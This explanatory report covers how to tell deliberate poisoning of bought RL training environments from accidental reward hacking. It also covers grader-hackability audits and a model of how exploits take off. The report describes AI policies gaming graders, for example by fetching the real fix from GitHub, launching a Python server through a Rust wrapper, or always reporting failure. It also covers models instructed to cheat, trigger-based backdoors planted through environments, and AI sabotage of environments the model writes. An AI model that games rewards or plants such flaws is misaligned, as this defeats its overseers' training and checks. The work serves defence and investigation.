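# Telling Deliberate Environment Poisoning from Ordinary Reward Hacking When a Reward Curve Climbs Too Fast

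## What can make one environment's reward climb unusually fast?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies train models this way on thousands of tasks, many of which they buy from outside suppliers as RL environments. An environment consists of the task, a workspace where the model attempts it, and a grader, which is the code or model that turns an attempt into a number called the reward.

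The reward in one environment sometimes climbs much faster than in others like it. The model may have learned the task, or it may have found a loophole, meaning any way to get reward without doing the task as intended. Researchers call exploiting a loophole reward hacking, and they mostly mean loopholes that nobody created on purpose. But someone may have deliberately altered the environment so that training in it changes the model as they wish, which is called environment poisoning. A lab that mistakes poisoning for a bug will patch one grader and keep buying from the same source, while a lab that makes the opposite mistake will accuse a supplier over a careless line of code.

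### One training step

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research institute Epoch AI, give a coding task as an example. The environment contains a software repository at a specific commit, with a failing test suite. The prompt asks the model to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests to check that they pass. When no such clear-cut check exists, another language model may grade the attempt against a rubric.

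A training step starts when the training software draws a task. The policy, which is the usual name for the model under training, then attempts the task several times over. The full record of one attempt, with its reasoning, actions and output, is a rollout. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model of 120 billion parameters on groups of 16 rollouts per task. The grader gives each rollout a reward, and the software compares that reward with the rest of the group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, the comparison takes a form that *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) writes as

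$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. The update raises the probability of what the policy did in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Suppose two of the 16 rollouts pass with a reward of 1 and the other 14 get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each pass has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. A rare success pulls hard.

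If all 16 rollouts in a group get the same score, the model can't learn from them, and Zarov's team drops the group. This is why buyers care so much about difficulty. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task whose pass rate reaches about 70 per cent may need replacing with a harder one.

The formula has no term for how a rollout got its reward. If one rollout in 16 passes because the policy found the answer in a leftover file, while the other 15 attempt a real solution and fail, the passing rollout has an advantage of about 3.9 and everything in it becomes more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, says that training reinforces such behaviour "just as it would reinforce a real solution". The incentive can be very strong in practice. In one software-repair environment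 that Zarov and colleagues audited, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the original repository or the text of the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

### What a reward curve plots

A reward curve plots the average reward, or the share of rollouts that pass, against the training step. Labs have reason to keep a separate curve for each environment, because a single curve for the whole run mixes easy and hard tasks in changing proportions. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows a noisy curve of this kind and attributes the variance to batches that may mix tasks from different families. A jump in one environment out of a hundred would disappear in such a curve. Separate curves make the jump visible, but they are based on less data. When a batch of a few hundred groups is spread over a hundred or more environments,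 each point reflects only a few tasks.

Zarov and colleagues also use the reward curves to choose which environments to train on. Their sampler standardises each environment's latest change in mean reward, adds it to a slow running average $g$, and draws environments with probability proportional to $\exp(|g|/0.1)$. With their settings, 15 consecutive rises of one standard deviation lift $g$ from zero to about 0.1, which multiplies the environment's odds of selection by about 2.7. An anomalous curve is therefore more urgent than it looks in a run of this design, because the sampler sends more training to an environment whose reward is climbing, whether the policy is learning the task or exploiting a flaw in the grader.

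The plotted quantity also matters. Avalon-M1's reward includes deductions for malformed tool calls and, in its multi-agent setting, for hiring fewer agents than the budget allows. The total reward can rise because the policy stops incurring these deductions, even if it solves no more tasks. The *Harness Learning* paper plots the task score beside the mean reward, so readers can check whether both rise.

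If the lab recorded where each environment came from, sorting the same curves by supplier takes very little effort. The investigator can then also compare the environment with others from the same company and spot faults that recur across its products.

### Who builds environments, and what arrives

A lab may build environments itself or buy them from specialised startups or older data vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which became known for selling human-labelled data. Barber and Denain add software companies that help build environments around their own products. Open repositories are another source. The Avalon-M1 team built most of the run's 147 environments itself but took many from public releases, some during training, and had trouble with nearly all the public ones.

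Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, according to the same interviews, and a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so many products go to several customers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes American vendors selling Chinese labs the same environments that American labs had already bought. A planted flaw in a shared product reaches several labs at once, but comparing their copies can show whether one customer received something different.

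Vendors usually deliver an environment as a container with the files, the operating system and perhaps a replica of an application, together with prompts and graders. ChinaTalk gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with a rubric for good slides that experts such as management consultants helped write. For coding tasks, vendors buy real companies' repositories, including the bugs and fixes. Scale AI's catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, offers environment set-up, automated verifiers, structured rubrics and recordings of professionals at work. Each part may have a different author, and the company selling the environment may have written little of it.

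Language models write some of the tasks and environments. One researcher at a young lab asked about the contractors who write tasks, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Another complained to Barber and Denain that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website", that is, have a model write the replica with little checking. So a model may have written a suspicious line for a contractor who never read it.

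### The candidate causes

**Real learning** can make reward climb abruptly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long flat stretches followed by a sudden rise in the pass rate, in models of different sizes and families and on tasks from symbolic puzzles to simulations of bouncing balls. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this pattern for tasks with many steps. Until the policy can reliably complete all the steps together, nearly all its reward comes from lucky guesses, which carry no useful signal. Once it can, the reward rises sharply. When the learning is real, the rollouts do the task, and there is usually some gain on similar tasks outside the environment.

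**The lab may have changed the training setup.** Zarov's team raised the time limit on rollouts from two hours to just over five during the run. Reward accrues until time runs out, so a longer limit can raise the score on a long task with no gain in skill. The team also merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Fixing a task that no one could solve, for instance because its statement was empty, would make the curve rise abruptly from zero. Such changes leave dated entries in the lab's logs and often move many curves together.

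The starting model can also make reward climb unusually fast. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) uses a small arithmetic environment in which the model can either solve the problem or tamper with the test. When as little as 1 per cent of the earlier fine-tuning data consisted of reward-hacking examples, the model learned to hack, and the hacking resurfaced during RL. Reward that stayed flat with one model can therefore start climbing with another, even if nobody has changed the environment. Chance matters too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the step at which hacking becomes dominant varies substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about behaviours at the edge of a model's ability, which it discovers by luck. A flat reward curve on a rerun therefore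 doesn't rule out a problem with the environment.

**An accidental loophole.** *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces many such surprises to the gap between a designer's implicit goal and the explicit objective. A cleaning robot penalized for visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cupboards. In coding environments, the loophole is often information left over from setup. The builder takes a bug and its fix from a public project, resets the repository to the commit before the fix, and uses the project's tests as the grader. If the builder copies the whole history and resets only the files, the policy can find the fix in the history. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report (2026) mentions that compiling the project with the correct fix applied can also leave behind files that reveal the solution.

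Reward can climb unusually fast even if no answers leak. One of the Avalon-M1 environments asked for a graphics driver, and 93 per cent of the visible test cases in one category expected the driver to report failure. Always reporting failure in that category accounted for about 80 per cent of each of the three best scores, which lay between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. An accidental loophole typically has a mundane explanation, such as a skipped cleaning step, and tends to recur wherever the same builder used the same script. Judging a particular case depends a good deal on how common accidental loopholes are compared with deliberate ones.

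**The supplier, as a company, may have planted a loophole.** A planted loophole is one that someone put in or knowingly left in. The motive could be commercial, since an environment is worth buying only if models improve in it, and a shortcut raises reward. It could also be hostile, with the supplier trying to change a customer's model for a competitor or a government. In that case the loophole may be incidental, because the aim would be a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports that attackers can embed such behaviours through several layers of the supply chain for AI agents, including the environment. A company decision involves many people, so an investigator would expect to find the same construction in different people's work, some internal correspondence, and reluctance to hand over the development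 history. One reason to doubt this explanation is that the supplier would be putting all its other contracts at risk.

**An insider**, whether an employee or a contractor, can act alone. Someone paid per accepted task gains from a grader that is easy to satisfy, and someone with a grievance or paid by an outside party might poison the environment deliberately. The suspicious changes would come from one account across several projects, while colleagues on the same contract produced clean work.

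**An outsider may have broken into the supplier.** A breach at Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, shows how exposed a supplier can be. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported for Fortune that a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code harvested credentials, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A second group, Lapsus$, later claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

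Both reports describe exposed data, and neither describes tampering with an environment. Thieves usually want something they can sell or use for extortion. But a stolen login that lets an intruder read a repository may also let them change it. Signs of tampering would be a difference between the environment and the supplier's own reviewed copy, or a change that nobody requested or reviewed. The supplier would also be a victim, and would probably be willing to share its records.

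**An AI model may have sabotaged an environment it wrote.** Most faults in model-written environments are presumably accidents, but a model could also have a tendency towards sabotage. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and others, in which a model that learned reward hacks in real coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotage. If such a model then wrote environments for the next one, it could introduce flaws without any human involvement. It is debatable whether the model would "want" to do this, but the investigation is much the same as with a person. Investigators would examine the prompts, the generation logs and the model's recorded reasoning. The same flaw would probably also appear in tasks the model wrote for unrelated customers, since the flaw comes from the model.

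### Why intent has to be inferred

This list raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the policy earns the reward properly, and the second is whether someone intended it to get reward improperly or to learn something else as well. The environment and the rollouts can often answer the first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes model-based judges that check whether passing solutions exploited gaps in the tests, and whether a task with no passes is really hard or merely broken. Khalifa's arithmetic environment goes further and compares the test result with the mathematically correct answer for every rollout. Neither method detects intent, and an environment that passes these checks may still be poisoned. The policy may properly solve a legitimate task while the grader also rewards some extra behaviour that no one asked for.

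"Deliberate" describes the intent of whoever wrote the code, not the code itself. In one case from the Avalon-M1 audits, the task was to build a database server in Rust, and a policy passed by writing a thin Rust wrapper that launched a Python server. This was possible because the isolation that should have blocked it had never switched on, the grader continued without warning, and a Python interpreter remained in the image outside the usual search path. Zarov and colleagues attribute the isolation failure to a program that does not work under their sandbox's restricted permissions, and the leftover interpreter to an incomplete clean-up. A suspicious reader would expect the same combination from a saboteur, and identical files would look far worse if they came from an unknown supplier.

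Abdelmaksoud, Rieck and Abedjan (2025), in *Towards Identifying Intent of Data Errors*, studied the same problem in tables of personal data, such as loan applications, where some errors are slips and some are lies. They changed entries in an income dataset and checked whether a classifier changed its prediction of whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In one record they swapped two digits of a capital gain, 2635 to 6235, which looks like a typing slip, and the prediction flipped. In another they changed the occupation from protective services to technical support, which looks more like a deliberate lie, and the prediction flipped again. In a third they made three coordinated changes, to the level of education, its numerical code and the country, and the prediction stayed the same. So neither the size of an error nor its effect is enough to show intent.

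Both points also apply to environments. A leftover branch is a small oversight that can expose the entire solution. This weakens one of the paper's proposed warning signs, a small change with a large effect, because small mistakes often have large effects in software. A planted loophole that the policy never finds is like the record with three changes and no result. An investigation that starts from anomalous curves will miss that loophole, so any poisoning attempts it examines will be ones that worked.

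Because no one can observe intent directly, the paper proposes scoring it between 0 and 1 from indirect signs, including who stands to gain, how rare the error is, how much effort it took relative to what it achieved, and whether comparable records show it too. The paper also sorts data fields by who can alter them, which may be its most useful idea here. An applicant can misstate an income but cannot edit a tax number that the authorities issue, so an error in the tax number points to a fault in the system. Likewise, a flaw in the lab's own harness, to which the supplier had no access, is not evidence against the supplier, and a flaw in a file that only one contractor ever edited leaves far fewer possible sources. The paper is a research plan about people who fill in forms. It offers a way of reasoning but no results or measured error rates.

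They also concede that an attacker who knows the data and its usual errors can produce manipulations that look like ordinary noise, and that most of the signs fail against such an attacker. Someone who knows little about the system can imitate that noise only roughly. A flaw that looks accidental is therefore weak evidence of innocence if the suspect knew the codebase and its typical bugs well, and somewhat better evidence if they did not.

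## How often are graders exploitable by accident, and how often by design?

When an investigator finds a loophole behind an anomalous reward curve, it helps to know how common loopholes are in ordinary graders. Several 2026 audits of public benchmarks, which are collections of automatically graded tasks that researchers use to compare models, found that loopholes are common. Nobody has a comparable count of planted loopholes, so estimates of how often they occur rest on judgement.

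### The audits

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with the tests that accompanied the real fix. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. A passing patch counted as a hack only if it also behaved differently from the real fix. To compare them, a second model wrote a small program for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran it on both the patch and the real fix.

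As the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 per cent). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs and hacked 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one. Some hacks were crude, such as a patch that returned the exact bytes the test expected.

The comparison with the real fix matters because a model that tries to cheat sometimes solves the problem. Sonnet 4 seemed at first to have hacked 14 tasks, but on three of them only the real fix had passed. When Rajan hid the real fix from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it. Rajan's first version lacked this check and put the rate at 28.6 per cent. That figure still appears in other work, including *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors. The rates could arguably be lower, since a patch that differs from the real fix may be a valid alternative. If only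 differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5.

Newer benchmarks do better, though not uniformly. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours on the previous version and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still hacked 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled, given one attempt with the tests visible and one without. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, it hacked 9 of 112. For both, Rajan counted a hack only if the patch failed an additional test that the reference solution passed.

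Two other audits cover terminal tasks, in which a model works at a command line, for example to configure a server or repair a script. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass the graders of 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without doing the tasks. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate exploitable tasks, of which 331, or 17.8 per cent of the original 1,860, remained after a second round of attacks judged by a model, with some checks by hand. In October an overlapping team, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), reported 409, or 22 per cent, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*.

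Both totals come from the same 1,860 tasks and the same number of successful hacks, 3,632. SETA, a benchmark of automatically generated tasks, contributes nearly the same number to each, 241 and 238. The other four benchmarks, all from the Terminal-Bench family, contribute 90 tasks to the first total and 171 to the second. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 14 of 89 tasks to 47. Zeng and colleagues describe their protocol in some detail but don't explain the change. The extra tasks can't all be candidates that failed the second round, because the second total is larger than the original pool of 395 candidates. The team may have changed how it counts Terminal-Bench tasks, but this is a guess, and 331 is the better documented figure. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a third report from the same group, gives 323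 of 1,968, where the larger denominator counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in two benchmarks.

| Tasks | Attacker | Hackable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 49 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | Rajan |
| Same tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | Rajan |
| Same tasks, real fix hidden | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32.0% | Rajan |
| SWE-bench Pro V2, 100 sampled | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23% | Rajan |
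| DeepSWE, 112 tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0% | Rajan |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, 62 tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.2% | Rajan |
| Five terminal benchmarks, 1,860 tasks | Three frontier models | 17.8% | Bercovich and colleagues |
| Same tasks | Same models | 22% | Zeng and colleagues |

### What a hackability rate measures

A hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. The clearest evidence comes from Zeng's team, which had several models attack the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks under identical conditions, with three attempts each. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully on 37.3 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 87.3 per cent. When the models could read the grader's code, the rates rose to 95.1 and 100 per cent. After up to 15 rounds of automated repair to the graders, Opus 5 with access to the code still hacked 71.6 per cent. A capable enough model that can see the grader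 will find a loophole almost anywhere, so finding one is very weak evidence that someone planted it.

A model's willingness to cheat matters as well as its skill. In the *Terminal Wrench* data, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts when instructed to cheat, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163 under the same instruction.

Unlike these attackers, a policy in training makes far more than three attempts, and the updates reinforce whatever worked, so it may find loopholes that an audit missed. But nobody tells it to cheat, and it normally can't read the grader. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, models trained by RL alone took up the hack in only 2 of 8 cases in Khalifa's arithmetic environment, which was built with a loophole. Many accidental loopholes therefore probably never show up in a reward curve.

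Some evidence comes from agents doing ordinary work. SWE-smith is a public training set of coding attempts, selected because they passed their tests. Rajan excluded attempts identical to the real fix, checked one attempt per task in 12 projects, and got a result for 873. Of these, 169 gave a different answer from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewer judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes (6.9 per cent of the 873) and most of the others harmless. The rate is between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent, depending on how this review is combined with a second model's. No person checked the verdicts, which weakens the evidence.

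The same procedure gave a rate of 5.4 per cent on a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3 per cent on a third, Open-SWE-Traces, where it found nine wrong fixes among 384 rewarded rollouts. Two of the nine were rewarded by accident, because the developers of the original software had bundled unrelated work into the same change as the bug fix and the tests covered only the unrelated work. A patch that ignored the bug report entirely got full reward. In a bought environment, this could easily have looked like sabotage.

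These percentages are shares of individual attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of hackable tasks. On DeepSWE, where 8 per cent of tasks were hackable, Rajan found only 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard's top models. RL could increase that fraction.

### Graders that reject correct work

The best-known benchmark audits of 2026 mostly found graders that reject correct solutions, not graders that accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8 per cent they checked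 for features the task hadn't asked for. Both faults make correct solutions fail. The 59.4 per cent figure is not a hackability rate, and it isn't the rate of flaws in the whole benchmark either, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, counting both tasks that reject correct solutions and tasks that accept incorrect ones. Human reviewers found that the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark was tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, put that share at 4.1 per cent. Rajan's attacks succeeded on 23 per cent of the sample from the repaired version. The audit and the attacks don't cover the same tasks, but the gap suggests that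 people who read tests miss loopholes that an attacker finds.

A grader that rejects correct work usually keeps a reward curve flat. It can also make a model more likely to exploit a loophole, because the exploit may then be the only behaviour that earns reward. Two ordinary test-writing mistakes are enough to produce a grader that both rejects good solutions and accepts a bad one, so this combination doesn't prove that the flaw was deliberate.

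Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its type. Still, checkers that compare a final answer with a reference mostly reject correct answers, unit tests tend to accept wrong programs, and language models acting as judges lean towards acceptance. One specialised judge was an exception, accepting only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2 per cent of correct ones. In one experiment they cite, single symbols or stock opening phrases got wrong answers past the judge 6.0 per cent of the time on average for OpenAI's o1 and 80.6 per cent of the time for Llama-3-70B. The same researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, which nobody had planted, and 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

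### How far this carries over to bought environments

Private environments probably have at least as many accidental loopholes as public benchmarks, though no audit confirms this. Benchmarks have had many users who report faults, and some have had expensive repairs, while a bought environment may have had one reviewer. Bercovich's team also points to pressure in the growing market to ship tasks quickly, often without anyone attacking the grader first. The audits mainly cover code, but vendors also sell office tasks that a model grades against a rubric, and those graders can be exploited through the model's weaknesses. On the other hand, a paying customer can return a bad product, and competent labs run their own checks before training. A new private environment may also avoid the contamination that affects public benchmarks. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce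 the real fix or details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Auriel W, who has worked on RL at Gemini, writes in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that vendors pitch what amounts to broken software. Her examples include a simulated customer-support desk that rewards the agent for marking a ticket as resolved even if the customer still has the problem, and a coding environment that checks only whether the tests pass. In both, the reward can climb quickly without the agent becoming more skilled. Another fault is an incomplete reset, where files or data from one attempt survive into the next and the agent gets credit for work it didn't do. Other faults would lower the reward, such as a simulated sales database that returns old data under load, so sensible decisions are penalized.

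She gives no counts and names no suppliers, and the article is partly a plea to vendors, so it can't establish a rate. It is consistent with the many repairs that Zarov's team had to make. She also uses "poison" for what an ordinary bug does to a training episode, so finding the word in a supplier's emails or bug tracker doesn't necessarily mean the supplier poisoned anything deliberately.

### Known poisonings and break-ins

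There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a supplier, or anyone working for one, poisoning an environment that a lab then used for training. Laboratory experiments, covered later with the rollouts, have shown that such poisoning can work.

The closest known event to deliberate environment poisoning is the Mercor breach, and press accounts of it mention only exposed data. There seems to be no public report of a similar breach at Surge AI, Turing or AfterQuery, which also sell training data.

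The lack of public reports is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. The Mercor breach became known partly because an extortion group claimed to have the data, and extortion only works if the victim knows about it. Someone who poisons an environment wants it to go unnoticed. An engineer at the lab who found the flaw would naturally delete the leftover file and record the incident as a bug. A lab that suspected intent would have commercial and legal reasons not to say so in public. Research doesn't fill the gap, since auditors look for flaws and don't investigate who introduced them.

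A little arithmetic shows how much the silence could establish. Suppose a lab has examined $n$ environments, would recognise a planted loophole as planted with probability $d$, and has recognised none. If a share $p$ of environments contain one, the chance of this happening is about $(1 - pd)^n$. That chance falls below 5 per cent only when $p$ exceeds roughly

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If the lab examined 1,000 environments, found no planted loopholes, and would have recognised only one in ten, it could rule out only that more than about 3 per cent of environments had one. Nobody outside the labs knows how many environments were examined or what fraction of planted loopholes the labs would have recognised.

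Poisoning through a supplier is also arguably attractive. An attacker who wants to influence a frontier model could scatter material across the web and hope that a lab collects it and that it survives filtering. Bribing one person at a company that already sells to the lab looks cheaper and more certain, since the lab has agreed to train on what that company delivers. At the prices Barber and Denain report for single tasks, a bribe could be large for a contractor and trivial for a government. Buyers also seem to know little about who writes the tasks. One researcher, for example, worries about contractors who use language models.

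The argument has a gap. The person offered a bribe may refuse and report it, or confess later, and payments leave traces, while someone who posts text on the web can stay anonymous. The lab may also inspect an environment more closely than it inspects any single web page. I wouldn't call bribery easy, but it is feasible for an attacker with modest resources, which is a reason not to set the probability near zero. There is no evidence on how many attackers have tried it.

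### The prior odds

Suppose an investigator has established that a loophole caused the anomalous curve. The odds that someone planted it, before any evidence about the particular case, are

$$\frac{p \, f_p}{a \, f_a}$$

where $p$ is the share of bought environments with a planted loophole, $a$ is the share with an accidental one, and $f_p$ and $f_a$ are the chances that the policy finds each kind during training. The audits suggest a value of $a$ between about 0.1 and 0.5. The 2 cases out of 8 in Khalifa's environment put $f_a$ very roughly at a quarter. Someone who plants a loophole for a policy to find should do at least as well as chance, so $f_p/f_a$ lies somewhere between 1 and 4.

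Only $p$, the share of environments with hostile poisoning, lacks any data. A range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 seems reasonable. Combining the extremes gives odds of poisoning from about 1 to 50,000 up to 1 to 25, and middling values ($p$ of 1 in 10,000, $a$ of 0.2 and a ratio of 2) give 1 to 1,000. The upper limit on $p$ is a judgement. A share of 1 in 100 is possible, and with the other middling values it would raise the odds to 1 to 10. But a lab with a thousand bought environments would then have about ten poisoned ones, and it would be a little surprising if no case had ever become public.

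The most dangerous kind of poisoning installs a hidden behaviour, and an attacker attempting it has good reason to avoid an unusual reward curve, because it attracts attention. These attacks will therefore be less common among environments investigated because of such a curve than among bought environments in general.

The odds that a loophole is deliberate are much higher if a milder form of intent counts. A contractor who notices that the grader is too lenient, and keeps quiet because the task has already passed review, has left a loophole in on purpose, and doing so takes no plan and little nerve. Nobody has measured how common this is, but such cases might make up one in a hundred of the loopholes that look accidental, or one in ten. An investigator should therefore decide which kind of intent they mean before choosing a starting figure, and should treat the middle estimate of 1 to 1,000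 as uncertain by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

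## Can the curve itself show which it is?

The anomalous curve is usually the first evidence an investigator has, but its speed mostly reflects how often the policy finds a loophole by chance and how much more reward the loophole gives than doing the task as intended. Neither depends on who created the loophole, so a fast climb can look incriminating even when nobody planted one. A small mathematical model shows why, and experiments with loopholes that researchers planted themselves mostly agree with it.

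### A model of take-off

Suppose the policy can attempt a task in two ways, by using the loophole or by working honestly, and uses the loophole with probability $p$. Honest work earns $R$ on average and the loophole earns $D$ more, so the average reward is $R + pD$. Let $p$ be a logistic function of a single parameter $\theta$, so that a small change in $\theta$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. A plain policy-gradient update moves $\theta$ in whatever direction raises the average reward. With learning rate $a$, this gives

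$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = a D\, p(1-p) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = a D\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

The square means that rarity slows the growth twice over. The policy seldom uses a rare loophole, so few rollouts push $\theta$ upwards, and each push barely changes a small probability. While $p$ is small it grows at about $aDp^2$, and the time to take-off is roughly $1/(aDp_0)$, where $p_0$ is the probability before training. The exact time until half the rollouts use the loophole, which is the onset, is

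$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{aD}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

The bracket is 1,013 when $p_0$ is 0.001 and 25 when $p_0$ is 0.05, so the loophole that is easier to find takes over about forty times faster. The climb from 10 to 50 per cent takes 13 of these units in both cases. A policy that starts at 0.001 therefore spends almost 99 per cent of the wait below 10 per cent, and then the curve rises steeply. The length of the flat stretch depends mainly on how hard the loophole is to find, and the steepness of the climb depends on $a$ and $D$.

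Real training samples a limited number of rollouts, so luck also matters. A group of 8 rollouts contains at least one exploit 0.8 per cent of the time if $p_0$ is 0.001 and 34 per cent of the time if it is 0.05. If a batch has ten such groups from the environment, an exploit with a $p_0$ of 0.001 appears in about one batch in 13. Until it appears, the policy gets no signal from it, and the first appearance can come at very different times in two otherwise identical runs.

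GRPO, the method described at the start, changes the model because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If $k$ of $n$ rollouts use the loophole and all the others earn the same lower reward, each exploit has an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$. $D$ has cancelled, so a loophole that pays slightly more gets the same push as one that pays far more. In very large groups the growth becomes

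$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

and the time to take-off grows only as $1/\sqrt{p_0}$. When exploits are so rare that most groups contain none, the exponent of 2 returns, multiplied by $\sqrt{n-1}$. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per group then roughly doubles the speed.

| Initial probability $p_0$ | Onset, plain update (units of $1/aD$) | Onset, normalised, very large groups (units of $1/a$) | Chance that a group of 8 contains an exploit |
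|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 8 | 34% |

The cancellation is only partial in practice, because some honest rollouts pass too. If the loophole always passes, $D$ is 0.98 when honest attempts pass 2 per cent of the time and 0.3 when they pass 70 per cent of the time, so a loophole should spread fastest in tasks that the policy can't yet do. But a correct method that the policy rarely tries at first also has a $p_0$ and a $D$, and its curve has the same shape, so a steep climb alone doesn't show that there is a loophole.

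### Planted loopholes can be fast, slow or ignored

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested the effect of $p_0$ directly. A one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a secret bonus for each story that contained a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81 per cent of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 per cent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 per cent and had reached 47.7 per cent after 100 steps.

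"Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" at the start but only about four times as fast. The large-group version of the model predicts a factor of about 6, which is closer than the plain model's prediction of about 20. The evidence is thin because the starting percentages match whole counts out of 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once in the initial sample.

The difficulty of the honest task also affected how fast the hack spread. Prime Intellect planted the same loophole in every run, a bonus for the word "silver", while changing how it scored a set of writing rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn anything, it almost never did, and "silver" spread to half the responses in 38 steps. When it could improve gradually on seven rules, the spread took 77 steps. When the task was so easy that every response got full marks, it took 47 steps, because only the bonus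 distinguished the responses.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader that was itself a language model. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets with four features each, which made eight runs. In six of them the policy learned to exploit the bias, with onsets between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it never did. (Their onset is the step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of top answers with the feature both pass a threshold, so the figures aren't directly comparable with SimHack's.)

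Within each dataset, the policy found a feature sooner if that feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. It found self-praise, which tended to go with poor answers, last in both. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how quickly a feature spread once found. In one setting, the feature took about 140 steps to spread from 20 to 30 per cent of answers at every bonus size. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to how hard the feature was for the model to produce, but they used GRPO, so the cancellation of $D$ may explain part of it.

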